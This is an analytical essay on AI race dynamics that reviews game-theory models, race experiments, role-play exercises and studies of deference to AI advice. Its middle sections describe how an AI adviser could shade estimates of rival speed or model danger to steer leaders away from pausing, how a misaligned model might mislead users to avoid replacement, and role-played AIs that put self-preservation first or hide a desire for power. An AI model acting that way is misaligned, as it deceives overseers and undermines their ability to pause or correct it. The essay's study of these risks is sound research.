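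The remedies depend on the same critical number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because each has enough to spend on both speed and safety. A firm can help itself by credibly committing to go slowly, since its rivals then have reason to slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think this may explain why some executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. Rules that bind everyone would relieve pressure they cannot escape alone. A government project that put safety first could also encourage private firms to be more careful.

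### Models in which rivals hold back

According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), competition leads to underinvestment in safety through a familiar mechanism. Economists disagree more about when self-interest is enough to limit this underinvestment.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete halt to a maximum speed of 1, and can change speed at any moment. Safety research and institutions advance at a steady, slower speed, g. When the more advanced firm's AI exceeds what that research and those institutions can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster that can grow with the gap. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a rate β.

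The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race. The authors summarise this in a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two limits:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two level firms cannot keep to the safe pace for good.
- Between that figure and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, firms can sustain the safe pace, and racing in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium.

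In one of their examples, the limits are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9. By their formulas, two firms that are level earn 0.40 each per unit of initial profit if both keep to the safe pace, and about 0.345 each if both race. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.340, slightly less than it would by racing. The leaders' choice would therefore depend on what they expected the rival to do, even if they agreed completely about the danger.

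Secrecy makes restraint harder. The longer a firm can develop a model internally before its rival sees it, the larger the lead it can build before the rival responds. In the middle range of danger, firms can sustain the safe pace only if that delay is short enough. Restraint is easier when safety improves faster and when firms are more patient about profits.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, much more bleakly, that rivals race however large the catastrophe would be, just as they would without the risk. It differs from Fudenberg and Koh's model on what restraint can achieve. If a catastrophe will strike a company whether or not it races, the size of the loss cannot affect its choice. In their model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger, at least until its rival catches up, so a larger danger gives it a stronger reason to slow.

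*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) considers rival countries choosing between a normal pace of development and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks seem greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The title refers to a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

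Others dispute that reading. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, because the prize is smaller than supporters of racing think and because racing makes opponents more likely to race. A philosophy teacher's essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, lets readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom. In the unpublished article *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that companies would settle at very low levels of safety, since all of them would do better with an agreement to publish safety research or even a lottery to decide who drops out. They would do better only if they could trust one another to honour the result.

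The distance between rivals matters too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, so a leader facing such a rival has less reason to hurry. However, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that players who were behind tended to take more risks.

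### A pause in numbers

None of these models includes an adviser who might be wrong or dishonest. The following example uses invented numbers to show where such an adviser could make a difference.

A company is ahead in the race and must either continue with its best model or pause to examine it. Winning safely is worth 1, a rival's win is worth r, and losing control of AI is worth 0. The chance that the company's model is misaligned is p, and the chance that the company loses its lead by pausing is q. Suppose for now that a pause removes the danger completely, that a misaligned model always leads to loss of control, and that the rival's AI is safe.

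If the company continues, it wins safely unless its model is misaligned, so continuing is worth 1 − p. If it pauses, it gets 1 if it keeps the lead and r if it doesn't, so pausing is worth (1 − q) + qr, or 1 − q(1 − r). Continuing is therefore better when p is below q(1 − r). With q = 0.5 and r = 0.4, that threshold is 0.30, so a company that puts the chance of misalignment at 0.4 should pause.

The company's leaders do not observe p or q. They get estimates, and an AI may supply them.

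| What the adviser reports | p | q | r | Value of continuing | Value of pausing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest estimates | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Pause |
| Less danger from the model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Continue |
| More danger to the lead | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Continue |
| A worse outcome if the rival wins | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Continue |
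| Two small changes | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.64 | Continue |

An adviser can push the company to continue without claiming that the model is safe. It can exaggerate how close the rival is, which the company's safety staff may be unable to contradict. It can also dwell on how bad the rival's victory would be, which is partly a value judgment and so has no correct figure to check against. The last row is the most worrying because two small changes together reverse the choice, though neither would alone, and an honest adviser could easily make errors of that size. In every row but the first, the leaders do the arithmetic correctly and still give up an option worth 0.70 for one worth 0.60.

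This power is greatest when the decision is close. Since q cannot exceed 1, the threshold cannot exceed 1 − r, which is 0.6 here. If the leaders have good independent evidence that p is 0.7, the adviser cannot justify continuing with any claim about the rival's speed unless it also persuades them to lower r. Safety staff who can reliably estimate one of the numbers independently therefore limit how far the adviser can sway the decision through the others.

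Now suppose the rival's AI also has a probability d of ending in loss of control. A rival's win is then worth only r(1 − d), and the threshold rises to q(1 − r(1 − d)). If the rival's AI is as risky as the company's own, with d = 0.4, the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.38, and pausing is only slightly better than continuing. At d = 0.5 the two options are equal, and above that continuing is better. The more dangerous the rival's AI, the less a company gains by pausing alone, because it may lose the lead and suffer the disaster anyway.

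The same danger makes a joint pause more attractive. If both sides stop for long enough to remove the danger and the company keeps its lead, the pause is worth 1 to the company, compared with 0.6 for continuing. An adviser who says "the rival is reckless" is therefore giving a reason to race if the only alternative is to stop alone, but a reason to negotiate if the rival might stop too. Leaders who ask only whether to continue or pause will see only the reason to race.

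Pauses may also achieve less than the example assumes. If a pause removes only half the danger, the resulting model still has a 0.2 chance of being misaligned. Pausing is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 when the rival's AI is safe, the same as continuing. An adviser could therefore defeat the proposal by persuading the leaders that further tests would teach them little. A short pause with a definite plan is harder to dismiss because it risks less of the lead. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to AGI and pause briefly before full deployment, but that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

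### Why an adviser might shade its estimates

A misaligned model has an obvious motive to mislead its users about a pause, since a pause could lead to its replacement, but an AI can also mislead them without any wish to survive. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) analyses an AI that knows more than the person it advises and aims both to be accurate and to serve that person's perceived welfare. These aims conflict when the truth is unwelcome, and the AI tilts its advice toward what the person would like to believe.

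People who underestimate the tilt mistake the AI's accommodation for information. People who allow for it still learn less than they would from a frank adviser, because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. In the example above, a chief executive who knew that the AI always halved p could double the figure. But if the AI said 0.2 whether the truth was 0.1 or 0.5, no correction would reveal which was true.

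Egorov and Sonin found that the distortion matters most when a person's preferences and existing beliefs diverge. They were writing about politics, but the finding fits a chief executive who wants to continue and fears that the model is dangerous. People who already know more get franker advice, so leaders have reason to hear the safety staff's evidence before they consult the AI.

Their analysis also suggests a practical check. A researcher can measure how far the AI responds to the facts, even when nobody can alter those facts, by independently varying a person's stated preferences and beliefs. A company could present the same test results to its model several times, sometimes as an executive eager to launch and sometimes as one eager to stop. If the estimate of p changes with the executive's stated preference, the board should give it little weight. The check would work less well if the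 model recognised it as a test.

### Whether companies that keep people in charge must lose

So far, leaders have been free to decide how much to rely on AI. According to the selection argument, competition takes that freedom away, because companies that keep people in each decision lose to companies that do not. The researcher Andrew Critch gave a version of this argument in his "production web" story, in which companies automate their management and the more automated ones outcompete the rest. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class dangers of this general type as systemic, meaning that they come from interactions among many AI systems and institutions and can arise without any single AI behaving badly.

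*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, applies the argument to managers. Nobody sets out to surrender authority, but replacing managers with AI comes to seem inevitable because refusing means an immediate economic disadvantage. Once AI-run operations set the pace, a company needs even more AI to keep up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, adds that companies will stop investing in human skills they expect to automate. A company that later wanted an independent human judgement might no longer employ anyone able to give one.

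Selection works through survival, so it could favour deference even if no executive felt race pressure. Whether it does depends on the risk of ruinous mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies run by AI grow 10 per cent a year faster than cautious ones, but each company run by AI has a 5 per cent chance every year of making a ruinous mistake. After ten years about 60 per cent of them survive, each 2.6 times as large as a cautious company that started at the same size, so the group has grown relative to the cautious companies. If the yearly risk is 15 per cent, only a fifth survive, and the group's size relative to the cautious companies falls by about half. The group shrinks in relative terms once the yearly risk exceeds about 9 per cent.

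Damaging errors can therefore protect companies that keep people in charge, as long as the damage falls on the company that made the error. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports this for ordinary harms. It argues that fierce competition should lead AI firms to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. It also finds signs that they neglect catastrophic risks, such as reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. If a catastrophe ruined cautious and reckless companies alike, no cautious company would be left to take over the market, so selection cannot correct the errors that worry safety staff most.

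The argument also depends on there being enough competitors, and enough time, for the slower ones to fail. A well-funded frontier developer could make slow decisions for years without failing, and with so few firms, luck may affect which ones survive more than any policy on AI advice does. But even two firms can produce an endless race in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The argument is more convincing for routine decisions than for the decision to pause. A company that insisted on human approval for every line of code would quickly fall behind. But a decision about whether to pause comes up perhaps a few times a year, and taking a week each time for people to deliberate would usually set the company back very little. A week would be a serious delay only if AI had greatly accelerated research, as it has in *AI 2027*. Until then, if a company hands its largest decisions to AI, convenience or trust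 explains the choice better than competition does.

### When staff would follow an AI's strategy

Leaders who accept an AI's advice still need employees to carry it out. In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) adapted an existing theory of business strategy to ask when employees would do so. In his model, managers make three decisions that have to fit together. For example, a luxury brand needs a suitable way of making its goods. Each decision has a correct answer, but nobody knows it for certain. A strategist, human or AI, studies a decision and recommends a choice.

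A strategist with formal control imposes the choice, but one without it must rely on influence. The manager either follows the recommendation, with a probability Gans calls agreement, or uses their own judgement. Agreement depends on factors such as shared ways of thinking, the strategist's credibility and how clearly it can explain itself.

Gans illustrates this with two decisions at a manufacturer. For improving the supply chain, he supposes that managers follow the AI 85 per cent of the time and a human strategist 70 per cent, because the AI can use past data to demonstrate its savings. For entering a new market, with little precedent, they follow the AI 40 per cent of the time and the human 80 per cent. He also assumes that, on the new market, the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, the human strategist 80 per cent and the managers 60 per cent. The company then makes the right choice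 about the market 64 per cent of the time with the AI's advice and 76 per cent with the human's.

Giving an AI formal authority makes the most difference when it has enough data to give useful advice but not enough to convince staff. It needs the least authority where its analysis is best, because staff follow it willingly. When it has very little data, its advice isn't good enough to impose.

A decision to pause a possibly misaligned model is more like entering a new market than managing a supply chain. There is almost no record of similar decisions, and safety staff have strong views of their own. On Gans's account, these staff would often reject the AI's advice, and someone with authority would have to impose it. The chief executive of a frontier developer already has that authority and can adopt the recommendation as his own, so the staff may never have to decide whether they trust the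 AI.

Gans's results assume an AI that is strong on data but weak on intuition and persuasion, which he calls a caricature. A language model that argues fluently fits this description less well, and might win agreement on questions where it has no special accuracy. Gans points out that an AI strategist could explain its reasoning to every department at once, which no human executive has time to do. That would help a good plan succeed, but it would spread a mistaken one just as efficiently. If an AI is right 50 per cent of the time on some question and the staff are right 60 per cent of the time, raising agreement with the AI from 40 to 90 per cent lowers the company's chance of choosing correctly from 56 to 51 per cent.

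Gans suggests that rivals may find an AI's announcements more credible than a person's, because they expect the AI to stick to its rules. He is writing about commitments to expand production, but the same credibility could also support restraint. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms must credibly promise to go slowly before their competitors will slow down too.

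## Exercises and experiments that put people in a race

Models of AI races show what a rational company would do given a set of payoffs, but real people may misjudge the payoffs, copy one another or hate losing. To study this behaviour, some researchers pay volunteers to play a simplified race and record every move. Others have a dozen people play presidents, chief executives and safety researchers, and watch what they decide.

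### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited paid participants through the website Prolific, paired strangers at random, and asked each to act for a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which took their company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which took it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The expected length was nine rounds.

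Unsafe development also paid more in each round. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, someone who won after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

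The researchers' formulas give the following average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

If these were the only two strategies, Unsafe would have the higher payoff at 10 per cent whatever the rival did. At 60 and 90 per cent, a player would do best by matching the rival's choice, as in the middle range of danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

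However, a player who always chooses Safe is easy to beat, because even the smallest lead wins the whole prize. A rival can make one Unsafe move, then stay Safe and finish half a step ahead. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that one move carries a risk of only about 7 per cent.

### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not fit their predictions to the results. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 rather than 60 per cent. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe.

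Neither prediction held. After the first round, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time, and their willingness to take risks had no detectable effect on that choice. A winner in the 90 per cent group who chose Unsafe that often had a roughly even chance of losing everything.

The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that players were not behaving as their original model predicted. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that account for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. About 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group.

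### The rival's last move and the distance between the players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* bases the claim in its title on exploratory analyses, which the researchers designed after seeing the data. These analyses used 2,888 choices that 338 players made from the second round onwards. They can suggest an explanation, but testing it would require a new experiment.

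In a regression that also included the player's own last move and position in the race, a rival's Unsafe move more than doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next. For someone otherwise equally likely to pick either option, that would raise the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 to about 70 per cent. Players also tended to avoid Unsafe after their rival had avoided it.

In the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance, which allows each pair of players its own general level of Unsafe play, the estimated effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs that settled into Unsafe play early.

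The evidence on falling behind is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant (p = 0.11) when the regression leaves out the player's first move of the game. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

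The rules could also explain why players who were behind took risks. Since a loser could not suffer a setback, a player with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe for the higher payment at no risk. Fernández Domingos and Han note that at 90 per cent, deliberately staying behind can be better than winning. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who starts with one Safe move and then chooses Unsafe stays half a step behind and collects 16.6 units over nine rounds. Choosing Unsafe from the start would produce a tie and an average of 6.8 units. A real company that fell behind would not be protected from its own accidents in this way.

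The researchers also modelled a population of players who tend to imitate whatever strategy earns most. At 10 per cent risk, the most successful strategy is to choose Unsafe every time. At 60 per cent, it is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 per cent, to start with Safe and then copy. When the simulated players follow the payoffs closely, Unsafe play almost disappears at the highest risk. Real players still chose it more than half the time, and the model fits their choices best when it includes a lot of random behaviour. This makes it hard to interpret those choices as a careful response to competition.

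### What the game leaves out

The experiment had no group that played without a rival, so nobody can tell how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher payment in each round.

Earlier experiments on contests fill part of this gap. According to the review by Fernández Domingos and Han, people often take greater risks when doing so improves their standing against others, when they have little chance of winning, or when more of the prize goes to the winner. The size of the effect depends on the rules, the person's current rank and gender, and whether they won or lost before. These experiments support the idea that competition can encourage risk, but few of them study a repeated race in which each risky move brings both progress and more danger. One from 2002 did have people compete for a patent over several rounds.

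The new experiment is less like a frontier developer in several ways. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while the danger that worries safety staff could also hurt the rival and everyone else. Each player represented a whole company, with no board to persuade and no safety staff to overrule. Players saw the exact risk after every round, so they had no reason to dispute or investigate it. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the committee argues mainly about how dangerous Agent-4 is and whether more tests would settle the question.

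Players also had no way to pause. Safe development was slower but still moved the company forward, and the researchers allowed two minutes for each decision. No human or AI adviser recommended moves. The experiment can therefore provide some evidence about trading safety for speed, but it does not test whether people under pressure stop thinking for themselves and follow an AI.

### Role-played races

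Role-played exercises include much of what the paid game omits. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, participants play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators ran 43 games over four years, almost 200 hours of play, and then drew lessons from what they had seen. This gave them long experience of how people argue when several powers want the same technology, but they were recalling games they had guided themselves, so their lessons are closer to the judgement of experienced observers than to a measurement.

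The AI Futures Project built its exercise around *AI 2027*. According to its *About Us* page, it has run more than 30 games, each lasting four hours with 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Play begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China, close behind, has stolen a copy.

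Most of the games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games end in a world war. In some games, the governments are too inattentive and lose power to the leading company. The AI Futures Project gives no count of pauses, agreements or overruled safety warnings. Since most games reach superintelligence, lasting pauses were probably uncommon, though players could have paused for a few months.

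Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because the organisers decide how close China is before the game starts. They chose April 2027 as the starting point because they thought it was the last point in their scenario that was anything like a robust prediction. A game that always starts with a rival close behind can show what players do under that pressure, but not whether they would behave differently with a two-year lead.

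### How roles and rules shape the result

The organisers control the pace as well. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game that Adler joined in 2025. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. The AI improved at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*, and a facilitator from that scenario's team guided play. Players who wanted to spend a month of game time on a decision had only a few real minutes to discuss it, so some of the haste in such a game comes from the time limit on each round.

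Having one man play the entire AI safety community also limited how closely the exercise could resemble a company. He sat beside Adler, across the table from the players acting as the American president and his chief of staff. Inside a company, safety staff may disagree among themselves, hold back evidence or threaten to resign. A single player can argue their case, but he can hardly reproduce the memo, the leak and the tense meetings that lead to the vote in *AI 2027*.

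A person who played in two of the AI Futures Project's games saw opposite outcomes depending on which government was competent and very worried about AI. In the first game it was the American government, which led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and humanity won easily. In the second, the organisers gave those qualities to China, which had less computing power and influence than the United States and little to offer in return for a pause. Even Brazil was afraid to support China's proposal, and the AIs won easily.

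Two games with different players prove little, but they are consistent with the view that the leading country's attitude matters more than that of the country behind it. They don't show that an American president would agree to pause, because the organisers of the first game made its president unusually willing to do so and used the game to explore what might follow.

Someone who plays a chief executive has to guess how a real one would act, and players who already believe that companies race will probably produce a race. People who work at AI companies may guess better than most because they know the people involved, but they have probably read the same scenarios as the organisers. The facilitators also have a position, since their group's *AI 2040* proposes delaying superintelligence. Agreement between the games and *AI 2027* is therefore weak support for the scenario, which itself drew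 on the same exercises.

### When a person plays the AI

Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The resulting AI was not evil but would put its own preservation above the good of humanity. He points out that his plans were probably worse than anything a superintelligence could devise. The other players were therefore deciding how far to trust a person pretending to be far more capable than he was.

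AI advice becomes important in some of these games. The person who played in both versions of the pause concluded that, once AIs pass a certain level of ability, everyone strategically important needs AI advisers, and the AIs then exploit any conflict among the humans. That is close to the claim that competition drives deference. In the same game, the American companies' safety tests mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, so they missed the AI's desire for power.

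This person also doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the games. A human player cannot demonstrate superhuman persuasion, so the players have to agree on how well it would work. If they assume that a capable AI can talk a president into almost anything, the president's deference follows from that assumption.

People playing the AIs have not always pushed for speed. In one game, the AIs were all misaligned and refused to build more capable successors because they did not expect to be able to control them. In another, the American AI stopped improving its own abilities and demanded that people it trusted take charge of the company, even though the race with China was still going on. People invented these choices, so they are poor evidence of what a real model would do, but they show that players who think through an AI's interests can find a reason for it to slow down.

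### Officials facing an AI crisis

RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises on how the United States government might respond to advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In each two-hour run, 10 to 16 players acted as the president's most senior security advisers. They first learned of a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. In the second part, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's computer networks.

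The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they suspected China, they wanted measures incompatible with the ones they would have chosen against terrorists or a rogue AI. They therefore considered it very important to find the source of the attack quickly. Many also thought the government lacked the expertise to analyse an AI and would have to rely on the companies.

The disagreement over blame bears on race pressure, although the scenario did not ask anyone to choose between safety and a lead. Officials who mistake a dangerous model's actions for a rival's attack could speed up when they should stop. And if they rely on the model's developer to tell them what happened, a developer that wants to continue has some influence over the answer.

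A second RAND scenario is closer to a race. In Two Moonshots, as Girven describes it, China announces a $200 billion effort to build artificial general intelligence within twelve months, and an American company says that it has already done so. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) places the scenario in the same series of crisis exercises. Girven calls the series a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason when technology moves faster than they can follow. The exercises can show what experienced people ask for and where they hesitate, but Smith and colleagues plan to wait for many more runs of each scenario before judging which policies are best.

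### Where the two kinds of evidence meet

The paid experiment and the role-played games both fit the idea that people take risks when a rival is close, but neither can show that the rival is the cause, because neither included a comparison without a rival. The rival's behavior may matter at least as much as its closeness. Players in the experiment tended to copy the other side's last move, and in the game where the United States offered a pause, China ended up accepting one. Both results suggest that when a leader holds back, its rival may do the same. This is encouraging for an agreement, but less so for a company whose rival has already decided to hurry.

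The experiment did not measure deference, and the games rely on people to play the part of AI systems that do not yet exist. Researchers could test deference more directly by asking teams to run a fictional company with a real AI model as an adviser. They would tell some teams that a rival was a month behind, others that it was a year behind, and the rest that they had no rival. On a few decisions, the model would recommend continuing when the team's safety staff had good evidence for stopping. Teams could use some of their game time to check the advice. If race pressure causes deference, the teams with the closest rival should check less and follow the bad advice more often than the teams with no rival.

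## Experiments and surveys on leaders who take advice from AI

Researchers have run parts of that experiment separately. Psychologists and economists have given people wrong advice from an AI and counted how many followed it, and a few have added a time limit or a rival. Few of their subjects lead companies, and none of the tasks below resembles a decision to pause a dangerous model. But the results show how readily people defer to AI when nobody is racing, which provides a baseline for judging whether a race increases deference.

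### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied it in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

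In the first experiment, 359 people each tackled seven puzzles. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and followed 93 per cent of the right answers it gave them and 80 per cent of the wrong ones.

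The 80 per cent figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. People who worked alone solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71 per cent when it was right and about 32 per cent when it was wrong, so good advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and bad advice lowered it by about 14. Having the chatbot also raised people's confidence by 12 points, although about half of its answers were wrong.

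Experts with their own view of a case are harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their overall performance, but in about 7 per cent of cases an expert who had been right alone accepted the AI's wrong estimate. More experienced and self-assured experts relied on it less. A leader who has no independent evidence about a model's safety is probably more like the puzzle-solvers than the pathologists.

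AI advice also makes people less willing to admit ignorance, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). When people with AI advice were paid for correct answers, they admitted ignorance more often, but still less often than people without AI advice. This may matter more for a pause than any single wrong answer. Safety staff who ask for a pause are asking their leaders to accept that nobody yet knows whether the model is safe, and a fluent AI adviser makes that harder.

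### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust algorithms too little. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Experience therefore protects people from bad advice partly by making them discount all advice, including good advice.

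An algorithm's early results also affect how much people trust it. Ortner had people play rock-paper-scissors with an algorithm's help. They often used its recommendations too little, especially if it made early mistakes, but relied on it more after early successes. In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders likewise come to trust Agent-3 after early successes.

People distrust algorithms less when they keep some control. *Beyond Black Boxes*, a study of AI tools for business strategy, summarises earlier research in which users abandoned algorithms after even minor errors, but were much less averse to them if they could adjust the recommendations slightly. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) similarly reports that people playing competing sellers handed their pricing to an algorithm more often when they could override it. Chief executives could therefore be more comfortable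 relying on an AI's advice if they can reject it, even if they seldom do.

### What hurry does

The scenarios depend on time pressure increasing deference to AI, and there is little evidence that it does. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, write that the effect of stress on people who make decisions with AI help is understudied. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which time pressure reduced it.

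In a second experiment by Shaw and Nave, 485 people solved puzzles with access to the chatbot, and about half of them had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone also solved one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No time limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its right answers | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed its wrong answers | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Solved the puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |

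The 30-second time limit made people reason less well on their own, but it did not make them consult the chatbot more or follow more of its wrong answers. One reason may be that typing a question and reading the reply takes up much of that time.

The pathologists did not have to ask for the AI's estimates, and time pressure did make them rely on the AI more. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper on the same task, reports that their average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it). They did not abandon correct estimates for wrong ones more often under time pressure, but Rosbach and colleagues found that their errors were larger when they did.

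Haduong and Smith had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants answered alone, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. The AI was wrong half the time. With a 30-second limit, people who also saw an explanation of the verdict became worse at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice. The drop was largest when ChatGPT had written the explanation. People took about 20 seconds on average, so they rushed more than the limit required. Leaders who overestimate how close a rival is could also rush more than they need to.

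A thirty-second limit is a poor model of the pressure on a chief executive with a two-month lead, who has time to read the safety staff's memo, question the people who wrote it and bring in outsiders. But he isn't free to take as long as he likes, because each extra week may help his rival. None of these experiments let people decide how long to take while making them lose ground the longer they took, which is the kind of pressure the scenarios describe.

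### What rivals and money do

*Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the effect of rivalry. Nearly 1,500 people estimated the nightly prices of Airbnb flats in Vienna, and about two-thirds of them received an algorithm's estimate before giving a final answer. Some earned fixed pay, some earned more for accurate estimates, and some competed in a tournament.

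Over the last five of ten estimates, people in the tournament moved about 7 percentage points further towards the algorithm's figure than people on fixed pay. People paid for their own accuracy, with nobody to beat, moved about 9 points further than those on fixed pay. Wanting to do well was therefore enough to increase reliance, and competing against a rival had no visible extra effect.

The people in the tournament also spent longer on the task, and the algorithm's estimates were much closer to the true prices than their own. Greiner and colleagues thus found that competition made people think longer and use good advice more, which differs from the case of a hurried committee accepting bad advice.

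In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, where the AI could be wrong, people with money at stake instead asked for AI advice less often and overrode it more. The two studies are consistent if incentives make people more careful about when to trust an AI. That would be reassuring about leaders with a lot to lose, provided they can recognise bad advice.

People playing against opponents also show a good deal of independence in studies. Rebholz (2025) had 107 people compete on price while an algorithm gave some of them advice biased towards high prices. The advice raised prices at first, but the effect faded. In a negotiation game described in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants bypassed the AI on 45 to 57 per cent of turns. Those who wanted its help reported 25 per cent more mental effort than those who preferred to play alone, so people may turn to AI because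 a task is difficult, even when competition does not lead them to.

The negotiation game supports one part of the case that competition produces deference. People who received the AI's proposals made them more conservative before sending them, apparently to stay on good terms with the other players. People gained more when the AI negotiated for them and nobody softened its proposals. Human restraint therefore cost money in this game, as the selection argument assumes.

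### Managers and executives with an AI adviser

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the chipmaker Nvidia's share price. As Çelebi (2025) explains in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, participants first saw a chart of the share's recent price, which had risen a great deal. Some then discussed their forecasts with peers, while others consulted ChatGPT. The peer groups became more cautious and more accurate. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse.

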